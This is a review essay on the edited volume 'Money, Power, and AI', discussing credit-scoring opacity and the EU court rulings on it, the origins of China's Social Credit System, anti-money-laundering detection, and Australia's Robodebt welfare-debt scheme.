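# Money, Power, and AI: Automated Banks and Automated States, edited by Zofia Bednarz and Monika Zalnieriute

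## The book and its argument about public and private power

*Money, Power, and AI: Automated Banks and Automated States* (2023) is a collection of twelve chapters about how banks and governments use software to make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or reclaim a welfare payment. Its editors are legal scholars in Sydney. Zofia Bednarz, of the University of Sydney, works on commercial and corporate law and on how new technology affects consumer protection. Monika Zalnieriute, of the University of New South Wales (UNSW), works on law and technology. Cambridge University Press gives two publication dates, 16 and 30 November 2023, and some libraries catalogue the book under 2024. The 262-page book is free to read online under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0), which allows copying and sharing with credit but forbids commercial use and sharing altered versions.

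The book grew out of a conference in November 2021. UNSW's announcement, *Money, Power and AI* (2021), gave the subtitle as "From Automated Banks to Automated States", which the organisers planned to keep for the book. The published subtitle is "Automated Banks and Automated States", a small change that removes the implied progression from banks to states. The Australian Research Council funded much of the work, and Bednarz also had a research prize from the Santander Financial Institute in Spain.

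Sixteen people, most of them academic lawyers, wrote the chapters. Bednarz and Zalnieriute also recruited a professor of artificial intelligence, a doctoral student in human-computer interaction, a sociologist who has practised as a human rights lawyer, and Paul Miller, the Ombudsman of New South Wales, whose office handles complaints about public agencies. Twelve contributors hold posts in Australia, and the rest work in Spain, the United States and Taiwan. None lists a job at a bank or a software company, which is a limitation in a book about what such firms do out of public view.

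### The terms

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software, with or without machine learning, to make or shape decisions about people. It includes both a spreadsheet formula that sets the amount of a debt and a model trained on millions of past loans. The editors treat AI tools as a subset of ADM, and their definition of ADM covers any level of human involvement in the final decision.

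The editors use "Automated Banks" for financial institutions that invest in and use new technology for efficiency and profit. "Automated States" are public administrations that adopt procedures, aims and technology similar to those of the banks. The second definition is a problem because it assumes the conclusion. Strictly, an agency that automated its work without copying the financial sector would not be an Automated State. Most of the contributors use the phrase more loosely, for any government that automates.

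Two terms from public law matter throughout the book. In judicial review, a court checks whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. In merits review, a tribunal reconsiders the decision and can replace it with a better one. Both are remedies against government, so someone whom a bank has refused a loan normally has neither and must rely on contract, consumer or privacy law instead. The editors want to question this legal divide.

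### The editors' argument

Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) set out the argument in *AI at the Intersection of Money and Power*, six pages at the front of the book. They begin with the power of finance over people, which they write "can be compared to that of governments" in most societies, although lawyers have traditionally classed banks as private actors. Banks and governments have also long worked closely together, exchanging information and making policy jointly.

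The editors also argue that companies developed and experimented with many of today's government tools for decades before any agency bought them, and that agencies took on a broader managerial culture along with the software. Governments, in turn, often fund the early development of tools that companies later sell. Trade secrecy and market practice hide both kinds of transfer from the public, so outsiders cannot see what the industry now uses or is building, and regulators cannot easily write rules for it. The editors therefore conclude that specialists in public law and private law are studying two halves of the same subject and should study it together.

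Bednarz and Zalnieriute also argue that the technology continues older practices. They think that talk of innovation flatters the people selling it, and that the innovation is "neither really new nor that beneficial" for those on the receiving end. They add that AI tools are only tools, with goals that humans set, and that nobody should overestimate their autonomy. If a scoring model merely serves a goal, complaints about the model should be directed at the board or minister who chose that goal, who cannot then blame the algorithm.

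The book's comparison of public and private power is plausible but thin. A customer can in principle try another bank, while a welfare claimant has only one agency to deal with. The editors could reply that this choice matters little if every lender consults the same data and reaches the same answer, but they don't do so in the introduction, and the strength of that reply would depend on how similar lenders' systems are.

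The transfer claim has a different weakness. It allows tools to pass from firms to agencies and funding to pass from agencies to firms, so it is hard to say what history would count against it. To be worth much, it needs particulars such as a named tool, a vendor, a contract and a date. None of the introduction's three footnotes supports the claim. One supports a McKinsey estimate that AI could add $1 trillion a year to the value of global banking, and the other two support definitions of AI.

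The editors say that neither the technology nor the behaviour it enables is new in itself, yet they call for new rules, frameworks and approaches. These positions are in some tension but don't contradict each other, because old practices can need new rules once they become common enough, and the editors do point to the growing use of the tools. But the chapters agree less about continuity than the editors suggest. The editors say the chapters "collectively" challenge the idea that AI is novel, which is hard to reconcile with their own summary of José-Miguel Bello y Villarino's chapter as being about the distinct nature of AI technology.

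### Where Social Credit came from

The introduction gives two examples of transfer. The first is China's Social Credit System, a loose collection of government registries, blacklists and ratings used to reward or punish people and companies for keeping or breaking rules. The editors say that it "has roots in automated credit scoring in the financial industry". They cite no source for this claim, but it can be checked against a good deal of specialist work.

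China's social credit system has roots in finance. In the early 1990s, officials were trying to build personal banking and credit rating, especially for rural borrowers with no documented financial history, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. China's central bank introduced "loan certificates" for businesses in 1992 (Chen, Lin and Liu, *Rule of Trust*, 2018). East Asia Forum's *The social credit system as method* (2023) also describes the central bank's first registry of bank credit, set up in the 1990s, and a 1999 report on a national credit management system whose focus was economic.

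The Wire China's *The Grand Experiment* (2023) tells a story from that year about Huang Wenyun, who made educational toys in Shenzhen and was losing money to counterfeiters. Huang toured eight American cities, decided that China needed credit ratings, and wrote to the premier, Zhu Rongji, to say so. Zhu approved, and Huang put 300,000 yuan into a research group that worked from the texts of 17 American credit laws. One of its members, the sociologist Lin Junyue, later pioneered the idea of a "social credit system" for judging how trustworthy businesses were.

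When the party leader Jiang Zemin took up the term in 2002, it still seemed to mean little more than credit histories for commercial transactions, like American FICO scores. Chen and colleagues trace how it then broadened through a 2006 plan that put tax payments and product quality beside loans, a 2007 notice directing agencies to start pooling such records, and the big 2014 plan, which covered government, business, society and the courts. According to MERICS, the marked shift away from financial credit began in 2011.

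The editors are right up to this point, but the words "automated" and "industry" don't fit their example. The loan certificates and the later national credit registry belonged to the People's Bank of China, the state's central bank, so what spread to other agencies had started in a public body. Private lending supplied a model, much of it American, but no Chinese bank handed over a scoring tool. There was also hardly any automation to hand over in 2018. Chen and colleagues, who were correcting foreign press reports, found that the official system used no AI, no real-time data and no automated decisions. Sesame Credit, a private score run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, did use machine learning, but private scores of this kind were not yet indispensable to the government's scheme. The one formal link that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, a 2015 agreement between Sesame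 Credit's parent company and the Supreme People's Court, sent data from the court to the company, the reverse of the direction in the editors' example.

One of those three authors, Ching-Fu Lin, later wrote chapter 10 of *Money, Power, and AI*.

Chen and colleagues expected the state to absorb private AI scoring eventually, but it had not done so by May 2022, when MERICS updated its report. The private technology sector was still outside the official system, which relied heavily on human investigations and decisions. MERICS called this system the "least digitised" of China's technology-driven monitoring schemes. Rongcheng, the coastal town whose points scheme became famous abroad, graded its 738,000 residents on 391 indicators with the help of volunteers carrying clipboards.

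Finance was also only one of several origins of the social credit system. Von Blomberg, in *China's Social Credit System Project*, identifies three: lenders needed credit information, understaffed regulators needed a way to enforce their decisions, and the Communist Party wanted a new means of building "socialist morality". Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden doctoral thesis, presents the whole system as a response to a perceived moral crisis. Commercial complaints, such as a toymaker's about counterfeits, don't explain why a town deducts points for extravagant weddings.

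Some scholars hold a version of the editors' claim that withstands these objections. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, describes Social Credit as the "financialisation of governance", in which the state and financial actors define trustworthiness, quantify it, and try to engineer good citizens with incentives. On this reading, the state adopted the lender's assumption that a person's record predicts that person's conduct. The assumption worked poorly outside lending. Jeremy Daum of Yale told The Wire China that the designers had hoped compliance in one area of law would predict compliance in others, but that the areas turned out to be less linked than they had thought. Wang Lu, a former official in the central bank's own credit department, accused local governments of "hijacking" personal credit. The closest match to a bank's method applies to companies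 and began only in 2021, when China's market regulator started a trial of ratings that estimate how likely a firm is to break the rules. The regulator uses these ratings to decide how often to inspect each firm.

This supports the editors' claim about managerial culture but not their claim about tools. Their second example is Robodebt, the unlawful Australian scheme that automatically issued welfare debts based on averaged yearly income. The editors say that data-enabled fraud detection had long been common in banking, which may well be true, but they name no bank, vendor or official through whom the practice reached the welfare agency. The similarity alone doesn't show that the agency's practice came from banking. The conference announcement had a third example, India's national identity system Aadhaar, which the editors dropped from the introduction.

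### Comparison or juxtaposition

The book mostly doesn't compare banks and government agencies on the same points, though its thesis calls for it. Bednarz and Zalnieriute divide the twelve chapters into three parts of four. The first, "Automated Banks", covers finance, and the second, "Automated States", covers government. The third, "Synergies and Safeguards", should bring the two together, but two of its chapter titles contain the words "the Automated State" and none mentions a bank. In that part, Cary Coglianese writes about American administrative law, Lin about a school district in Houston that scored its teachers by algorithm, and Zalnieriute about the limits of procedure as a check on state power. Only Tatiana Cutts's chapter, on human supervision of automated decisions, isn't specific to either sector.

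The best material for the thesis is scattered across other chapters. Doron Goldbarsht's chapter, in the first part, concerns money laundering, where the law makes banks watch their customers for the state and, in the editors' summary, gives the industry "unprecedented power". Public and private power work as one system here, without an agency copying a bank. Lin's Houston case also comes close, since the editors present it as a study of the blurred line between public and private authority in the design and use of automated tools. Neither chapter follows one technique through both sectors to see whether the law treats the same error differently. That comparison would show the benefit of studying the sectors together, but readers have to assemble it from separate chapters.

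### Reception

The most prominent response to the volume is its foreword, by Frank Pasquale, the American law professor known for *The Black Box Society*, a book on secret algorithms in finance and online search. Forewords are invited endorsements, and this one is warm. Pasquale calls the collection ambitious and says that it advances an established conversation "significantly". He also makes two points more clearly than the editors do. The first is that banks and agencies are growing alike because they use similar tools. This is more cautious than claiming that practices transfer from one to the other, and easier to defend, because it doesn't require showing who copied whom. The second is that automated finance makes careful, individual supervision more necessary but also tempts supervisors to rely on automated tools of their own, which may be inadequate. Pasquale is milder about the technology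 than the editors, who call ADM tools "neither reliable nor transparent". He says that the dose makes the poison, and that better computing must sometimes undo what worse computing has done.

No journal appears to have reviewed the volume as a whole. A notice on the Living Library, a website that lists new work on governance, repeats the publisher's description. Later writers do not seem to have adopted the pairing of Automated Banks with Automated States.

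In December 2025 the publisher's website showed two citations of the book, a number too low to take at face value. The site draws on Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. *I know my paper was cited*, a post by Crossref on its community forum, explains that a citation is counted only if the citing work is itself in Crossref, its publisher has deposited the reference list, and the software matches the reference to the right identifier. A wrong page number can be enough to prevent a match. Edited collections are probably undercounted more than most books, because scholars tend to cite the single chapter they used, and if that chapter has its own identifier, the citation is counted for the chapter and not the book.

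## Banks: how the law keeps credit decisions secret

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant often cannot find out why. Bednarz and Przhedetsky (2023) argue in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It*, the book's fourth chapter, that the law is partly to blame. They define opacity as anything that stops an applicant or a regulator from seeing how a lender reached its decision, including secrecy, legal protection and technical complexity. They argue that organisations choose opacity, often deliberately, and that some rules permit it while others reward it. They don't compare jurisdictions systematically, and their examples come mainly from the United States, Britain, the EU and Australia, so only an imaginary applicant would meet every obstacle they describe.

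### What the applicant can find out

The applicant begins with a credit score. FICO, one of the best-known scoring companies, publishes the weights of its five categories. Payment history counts for 35 per cent, amounts owed for 30, length of credit history for 15, and new credit and credit mix (the variety of a person's loans) for 10 each. So the applicant knows that paying on time matters more than opening a new card, but not how FICO grades behaviour within a category. One bill paid three weeks late might lower the score by a few points or by many, and the applicant cannot tell which from the 35 per cent figure. Other scoring companies may use different weights.

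Lenders also feed the score into their own models, along with other data. Some have reportedly used college grades and the time of day a person applied. Australians have complained that lenders refused them loans because of takeaway orders and streaming subscriptions.

Most countries require lenders to tell refused applicants something, but sometimes very little. British lenders need not give reasons even when an applicant asks, and only have to name the credit reference agency they used, if any. Bednarz and Przhedetsky argue that requiring lenders to say more would rarely help, because a model considers too many features for any feedback to be meaningful. This goes too far, and later in the chapter they recommend such feedback themselves, in the form of counterfactual explanations, which tell applicants what would have changed the result. A bank whose model has a thousand inputs can still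 tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had owed £4,000 less, but British law does not require it to.

Even if an applicant presses the bank for details, the bank may not have them, because lenders commonly buy their models from outside suppliers. Patent and copyright law protect algorithms poorly, so suppliers rely on trade secrecy, which lasts only as long as they keep the secret. The bank may therefore have to take the supplier's word that the model is fair. Companies claim secrecy for data sets and inferences as well as for code. Less convincingly, Bednarz and Przhedetsky quote a law review article's claim that secrecy around credit models contributed to the 2007–2008 recession, but they don't explain how.

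They also feared that trade law would add to the secrecy. When they wrote, members of the World Trade Organization were negotiating an e-commerce agreement that might ban governments from demanding access to source code. The EU, Japan and the United States were among the ban's supporters. It would hinder some audits, though an auditor who tests a model from outside doesn't need the code.

Privacy law could help people get around this secrecy, because it lets them see and correct data about themselves, but it covers only personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) excludes anonymous information, meaning information that doesn't relate to an identifiable person. Bednarz and Przhedetsky imagine a profile that contains someone's age, clothes size, health problems and household income but no name or address. A firm could argue that the profile describes a type of customer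 rather than a particular person.

Information that people never supplied but a model inferred about them causes similar problems. One study cited in the book found that liking the "Hello Kitty" page on Facebook correlated strongly with being African American and holding Democratic views. A lender with data like this could discriminate by race without recording anyone's race. Facebook has argued that inferred information should not get all the protections that Australian privacy law gives personal information.

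Bednarz and Przhedetsky first treat the legal status of inferences as an open question, but then conclude that "privacy and data protection rules do not apply" to either de-identified or inferred data. That conclusion is too broad, because a credit score is itself an inference about a named person, and the EU's highest court has since treated it as personal data.

The remaining obstacles come from rules meant to help consumers. Under product-governance rules, which the EU, Britain, Hong Kong, Australia and Singapore have adopted in some form, financial firms must make sure their products suit the people who buy them. Many of these regimes require a firm to define a target market for each product and take reasonable steps to sell only within it, so the firm has to know something about its customers. Australian guidance mentions income, employment status and whatever a firm can reasonably infer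 from a postcode. Under the guidance, firms should also consider vulnerabilities such as mental illness, family violence and job loss.

Bednarz and Przhedetsky conclude that the law mandates digital profiling, but the guidance they quote is looser. It refers to the likely circumstances of a consumer "or a class of consumers" and to data that a firm may already hold, so fairly crude categories might be enough to comply. A firm that wanted more data anyway can clearly use the rules as an excuse.

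Open banking lets customers direct their bank to pass their financial records to another company. Instead of answering questions about income and spending, an applicant for credit can now hand over ten years of transactions. The questions showed the applicant what the lender cared about, but a bulk transfer doesn't, and the applicant can't hold back payments to a pharmacy or a liquor shop. People with little data to share, such as new immigrants and victims of domestic violence, may face refusal or higher prices even if they are low-risk.

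### The remedies and their costs

Bednarz and Przhedetsky divide the possible remedies into those that prevent harmful systems, those that inform consumers and those that empower regulators.

Prevention could mean limiting the data lenders use. Denmark lets financial firms use social media data for marketing but not for judging creditworthiness. When the chapter appeared, the EU was considering a consumer credit directive that would stop lenders from judging creditworthiness with personal social media and health data, including data about cancer. That would answer the complaint that lenders treat all data as credit data, but only for the listed sources, and Bednarz and Przhedetsky concede that regulators would struggle to keep the list up to date. They suggest instead listing the data lenders may use. A similar rule already allows American health insurers to consider only family or individual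 coverage, location, age and smoking history. Even that list includes location, which can stand in for race.

Time limits on credit data have similar gaps. Denmark deletes a negative credit record after five years, even if the debt is unpaid. But a deletion rule may not cover data that a lender bought elsewhere, or a secret profile that groups the applicant with other people.

Informing consumers is the weakest of the three. Sri Lanka's single credit bureau gives each person a score between 250 and 900, and Australians can get a free credit report every three months, but consumers have to find any mistakes themselves. In one American study of 1,001 consumers, 26 per cent found inaccuracies in their reports. A bank with enough data can also bypass the bureaus and build its own score, which the applicant never sees.

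Regulators could read a model's code, use software that explains its outputs or feed it dummy data. Dummy data looks the most promising, because a regulator could submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their postcode and learn whether the postcode changes the result, without publishing the supplier's code. This counts against the chapter's boldest claim, that corporate secrecy and consumer rights cannot coexist, since a company can hide its model from competitors and still let a regulator test it.

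A stricter proposal would make firms prove a causal link between the data they use and the risk they are pricing. Android users are reportedly safer drivers than iPhone users, but a car insurer could not base prices on that difference unless the phone itself caused it. New York's financial regulator already asks life insurers for a "valid explanation or rationale" when they use outside data. Bednarz and Przhedetsky concede that a causal rule might lead firms to collect more data in order to prove the link. Their concern is justified, because an insurer would need to know customers' ages and incomes to show that the phone isn't just a proxy for them.

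### What European law now answers

The problem of the bought-in model reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in October 2021, and the court ruled on it in December 2023, a few weeks after the book came out. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. If the lender alone had made the decision, SCHUFA owed her no detailed explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't have the information.

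The CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then there must be safeguards, such as a way to contest the result.

This answers the complaint about suppliers only where the score largely determines the lender's decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, pointed out that the judges relied on the German court's account that lenders almost always refuse applicants with poor scores. The lender in chapter 4 mixes an outside score with many other kinds of data, and could say that it doesn't draw strongly on any of them. If that lender refuses people automatically, its own refusal is the decision and the GDPR still applies. The applicant is in a weaker position if an employee approves each refusal.

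The CJEU addressed trade secrets directly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The credit firm told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested her credit was very good.

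The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because it isn't intelligible, and the firm could not refuse to explain the system because it was complex. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual explanation that Bednarz and Przhedetsky recommend.

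A company that claims a trade secret must now hand the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU ruled that Austria could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling largely answers the chapter's central complaint, by a route that the chapter rules out. The judges also said that the customer could ask for the credit profile itself, so EU privacy law clearly covers some inferred data, though not profiles that identify nobody.

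These rights take a long time to enforce. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and more than five years later the customer was still trying to enforce that decision, in a dispute about €10 a month. The rulings also don't cover open banking or product governance, and they don't bind lenders in Australia, where much of the chapter's evidence comes from.

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI systems, addresses the complaint that regulators can't see inside credit models. It classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which requires risk management, data governance, documentation and record-keeping. These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, on the ground that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The National Law Review's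 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the deferred uses, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

The amendment now lets companies that use a high-risk system, and not only those that supply it, process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank could therefore check a supplier's model for bias itself, but it would need more sensitive data about its customers, the same trade-off as with causal proof.

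### The same rules for people and machines

The first part of Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), *Automated Banks*, opens with a chapter on EU law by Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, who is more comfortable with automation. The chapter starts from functional equivalence, the principle that an automated decision should get the same legal treatment as a human decision that does the same job. It adds technology neutrality, which forbids discrimination against a method just because it is automated. Together, these principles allow a bank to automate any decision unless a specific rule prohibits it. The automated version must meet the rules that would apply to a person doing the same work, so software that gives financial advice must comply with the law on financial advice.

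Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell also treats the bank as the "operator" of its systems, because it controls them, or should be able to, and benefits from them. If a scoring system unjustifiably rejects members of some group, the bank is the offender. It cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software or the developer, though it can take legal action against the developer afterwards.

This gives the applicant someone to sue, which is valuable. But equivalence only extends existing protections to automated decisions, and there may be none to extend. A British lender that doesn't have to explain a human refusal doesn't have to explain an automated one either, so a neutral rule can preserve the secrecy criticized in chapter 4. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell accepts that old rules don't always fit AI and wants specific requirements for explanation, human oversight and review. The SCHUFA case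 shows why holding the bank responsible isn't enough, since a bank can be fully liable for a refusal it can't explain.

### Advice for people with little money

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell says robo-advisers, which recommend investments automatically, improve financial inclusion by bringing affordable advice to people on low incomes. In the next chapter, Paterson, Miller and Lyons are much less sure of this benefit.

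A robo-adviser typically gives the customer a questionnaire about goals and appetite for risk, then matches the answers to one of the firm's existing portfolios. When the chapter was written, this usually ran on hand-coded rules, despite the talk of AI. Budgeting apps sort a customer's bank transactions into categories and display them. Most are free and earn money from advertising, referral fees and, in some cases, selling data, usually in aggregated form.

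Neither product has much to offer someone who is short of money. Robo-advisers require a minimum investment, which a person without savings can't make. An app that recommends cutting discretionary spending is no use to someone who has none to cut. It may also misclassify spending, for example by treating menstrual products as a luxury. Customers turn to these tools because they lack expertise, so they can't easily judge the quality of the advice. Paterson, Miller and Lyons think that useful tools for poorer people, such as help with finding affordable loans, would probably need government support, because firms can expect little profit from them.

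They admit that little research exists on how well any of these tools serve consumers, so their case, like the opposite one, rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Their reasoning is good but limited, and the point about minimum investments alone should make anyone cautious about claims of inclusion. A fair test would follow poorer users for a year or two and compare their debts and savings with those of similar people who had no app.

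### The case for more detection

Goldbarsht wants banks to use more AI to catch money launderers. Most banks monitor transactions with fixed rules that raise an alert when a payment crosses some threshold, and an employee then investigates. Goldbarsht reports that more than 98 per cent of these alerts are believed to be false. Criminals can also learn the thresholds and stay below them. Machine learning might do better on both counts by finding unusual patterns that nobody wrote a rule for.

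The best evidence in the chapter comes from a pilot at United Overseas Bank in Singapore, where machine learning raised true positives in transaction monitoring by 5 per cent and cut false positives by 40 per cent. That would save a lot of staff time but catch hardly any more criminals. If the bank started near the general rate of 98 false alerts in every hundred, it would afterwards have about 59 false alerts and 2.1 true ones, so roughly 97 per cent of its alerts would still be false.

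Goldbarsht also argues that the steady flow of fines shows that banks' current systems are inadequate. Some of the examples don't support this, because better detection doesn't help much when a bank is evading the controls or ignoring what it has found. In 2009, Credit Suisse paid US$536 million and Lloyds paid US$350 million for deliberately removing or falsifying details in payment records so that American banks would not notice the transfers. Commonwealth Bank of Australia kept doing business with customers it already suspected.

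Goldbarsht acknowledges that the models are hard to explain to supervisors, can learn old mistakes from their training data, and may treat location as a proxy for race or religion. The chapter's proposals still conflict sharply with chapter 4, where Bednarz and Przhedetsky object to banks assembling ever more data about their customers. Goldbarsht wants monitoring systems to combine transactions with customer profiles, and would like policymakers to consider more sharing between banks, which privacy rules now restrict. Goldbarsht also thinks the main concern should be how banks use data, not how much they collect. Chapter 4 gives reasons to doubt that collection and use can be separated, because a bank that holds detailed records for one purpose has a strong incentive to use them for others.

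Bednarz and Przhedetsky want refused customers to get reasons, but international standards against "tipping off" discourage a bank from telling customers that it suspects them. There is a good case for this secrecy, since a launderer who knows what triggers an alert can split up payments to avoid it and go on laundering money. Scoring companies could make the same argument about credit, but it is weaker there, because a borrower who pays every bill on time to raise a score becomes a better borrower.

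The draft of the AI Act that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell analysed made a similar distinction, classing credit assessment as high-risk but exempting systems that detect financial fraud. The two are harder to separate inside a bank, where both kinds of system can use the same transactions. Suppose a fraud model flags a customer, the credit model takes the flag into account, and the bank refuses credit. The bank may then owe the customer an explanation that it can't give without revealing its suspicion. One solution would be to follow the court's approach to trade secrets and have the bank show an authority what it can't show the customer.

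## Governments: automated welfare and administration

Robodebt is the main case in the book's chapters on government, and it is a good test of whether automation harms people or only carries out a policy that would have harmed them anyway. The fullest account is the fifth chapter, *The Automated Welfare State* (Carney 2023), by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney. He writes partly as a participant, because he ruled against the scheme in 2017, when he was a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed the merits of federal decisions.

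### How the scheme created false debts

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers may give the tax office a single figure for the whole year. The Robodebt system compared the tax office's figures with the income people had reported. If someone couldn't explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and recalculated the benefit.

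In an example with illustrative figures and simplified benefit rules, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. She earns nothing while claiming, reports this truthfully, and correctly receives A$600 for each of 13 fortnights.

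Robodebt divides her A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and counts A$1,000 as her income in each, including those when she had no job. On that income, her benefit would have been A$200. The system therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, and bills her A$5,200. A 10 per cent penalty could raise the bill to A$5,720.

This matches the official description of the method if the woman's employer reported her earnings for the whole financial year. A Royal Commission, the most serious kind of Australian public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the system averaged earnings over whatever period the employer had stated. If her employer had stated July to December, the average would have been A$2,000 and she would have had no debt. But employers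 didn't have to give a period more precise than the financial year, and they often stated the whole year.

The letters made things worse by asking people to confirm their earnings for the period. The woman in the example might well confirm A$26,000, because it is correct. Either confirming the figure or ignoring the letter triggered the averaging, and pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. To disprove a debt, people might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

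The expert who analysed averaging for the Royal Commission also wrote, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, that the method was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

None of this required AI, and the false debts didn't require automation either. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on employers' figures when people didn't reply. Automation increased the scale, since staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, while the online system sent out 20,000 letters a week. The projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, but the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers.

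Government lawyers also warned officials in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Carney is therefore right that "automation as such has not been the issue". He credits earlier computer systems with preventing worse mistakes as the welfare agency lost experienced staff.

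### Why review didn't stop it

Anyone with a false debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) to review it, but hardly anyone did. Carney estimates that the AAT corrected only 0.05 per cent of Robodebts. People needed some confidence and help to appeal, and the agency's debt calculations were full of acronyms that even tribunal members had to work through slowly.

Many of those who did appeal won. Members of the AAT's first tier set debts aside because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department fixed those debts and kept averaging everyone else's income, rather than appealing to the second tier, where the cases would have become public. The AAT didn't publish first-tier decisions, so other people with the same problem couldn't learn that the argument worked.

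Carney says the government "gamed" merits review by leaving more than 200 adverse rulings unappealed. The true number was probably higher, since a minister said in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the commission had found at least 424 such cases. Even that is small compared with the roughly 433,000 people against whom the government asserted unlawful debts. The judge who approved the latest compensation, Beach (2026), gave that figure in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

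The commission largely supports Carney's account. It found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in his rulings and later ones, as reported in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. But "merits review failed" is too simple, because the tribunal members got the law right more than two and a half years before the government gave way.

In 2018, after a decision of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) relied on an article by Carney, officials asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm advised in a draft that income averaging was not permissible, but the officials did not have the draft finalised or act on it. A statute already required the department to have due regard to relevant AAT decisions, but this duty had little effect because the decisions were not public.

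Judicial review eventually succeeded, but narrowly. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The second, *Amato*, ended in November 2019 when the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. Carney thinks the government could have avoided that ruling too if it had been willing to pay interest on the money it had taken.

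He concludes that courts and tribunals deal with individual grievances, and that a faulty system needs a remedy for everyone it affects. He suggests publishing first-tier rulings and allowing something like a class action in the tribunal. These are his best proposals because they respond directly to what went wrong. He is less enthusiastic about requiring impact assessments before a system starts, as Canada does, because these depend on industry's cooperation. He has little faith in voluntary ethics codes.

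### The ladder of risk

Carney organises his other cases loosely around a ranking of risk by Paul Henman, another Australian scholar. Henman considers the risk lowest when software recognises patterns, higher when it sorts people into categories, and highest when it predicts what will happen to them.

Nadia was a chatbot for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled Australians. It was supposed to take over some of the contact with clients. It would read a client's emotions and might mention a favourite sports team to lighten the conversation. To improve, it needed continuous access to data about real clients. The NDIS agency stopped after a pilot because one wrong decision could disrupt a person's life. Carney doubted in 2023 that chatbots were good enough for this work. They have improved a great deal since then, but a fluent chatbot can still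 give someone the wrong answer about their care.

In 2021 the agency proposed to replace its staff's reading of medical reports with standard tests of what a person could do. The scores would determine who was eligible and sort each person into one of 400 template budgets. There was a decent argument for the tests, since applicants with a good set of recent medical reports had an advantage over those without one. Critics called the plan "robo-planning" and expected smaller, less suitable packages. Federal and state ministers abandoned it in July 2021.

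The most advanced tools predict how long a jobseeker will stay unemployed. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a probability from a person's characteristics. The result determines how much help a jobseeker gets, and caseworkers have little scope to change it. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers use similar tools but make the final decision themselves.

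A Flemish tool uses machine learning for the same purpose. Foreign-born jobseekers were 2.6 times as likely as others to be wrongly rated high-risk. Carney points out that the harm depends on what follows. The mistake may even benefit jobseekers if it leads to an offer of voluntary training, but it punishes them if it leads to compulsory work for benefits.

This point undermines Henman's ladder. Robodebt did more damage than any other system in the chapter, yet it predicted nothing and used simple arithmetic. Nadia was on the lowest rung, yet its own agency thought it too dangerous to release. The ladder may be a fair guide to how hard a system is to check, but the damage depends more on what the agency does with the result and whether a person can get it changed.

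### Whether software narrows policy

Carney's larger fear is that software will limit which policies governments consider. Australian governments say they want personalised services, but personal judgement needs skilled staff, who are expensive. Software is much cheaper and works best with fixed rules and standard categories. A government that wants to save money will tend to design programmes that software can run, and people with unusual circumstances will fit them badly.

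The evidence for Carney's theory is mixed. In Ontario, welfare software displaced caseworkers as decision-makers, and they had to invent complicated workarounds to regain some of their discretion. His theory would predict this. But his history of the Australian disability pension suggests another cause. In the 1990s the government stopped asking whether a particular applicant could get a real job and began scoring impairments from printed tables. This and related changes cut the number of people who qualified. Since eligibility narrowed even with printed tables, a wish to spend less may explain both the tables and the software.

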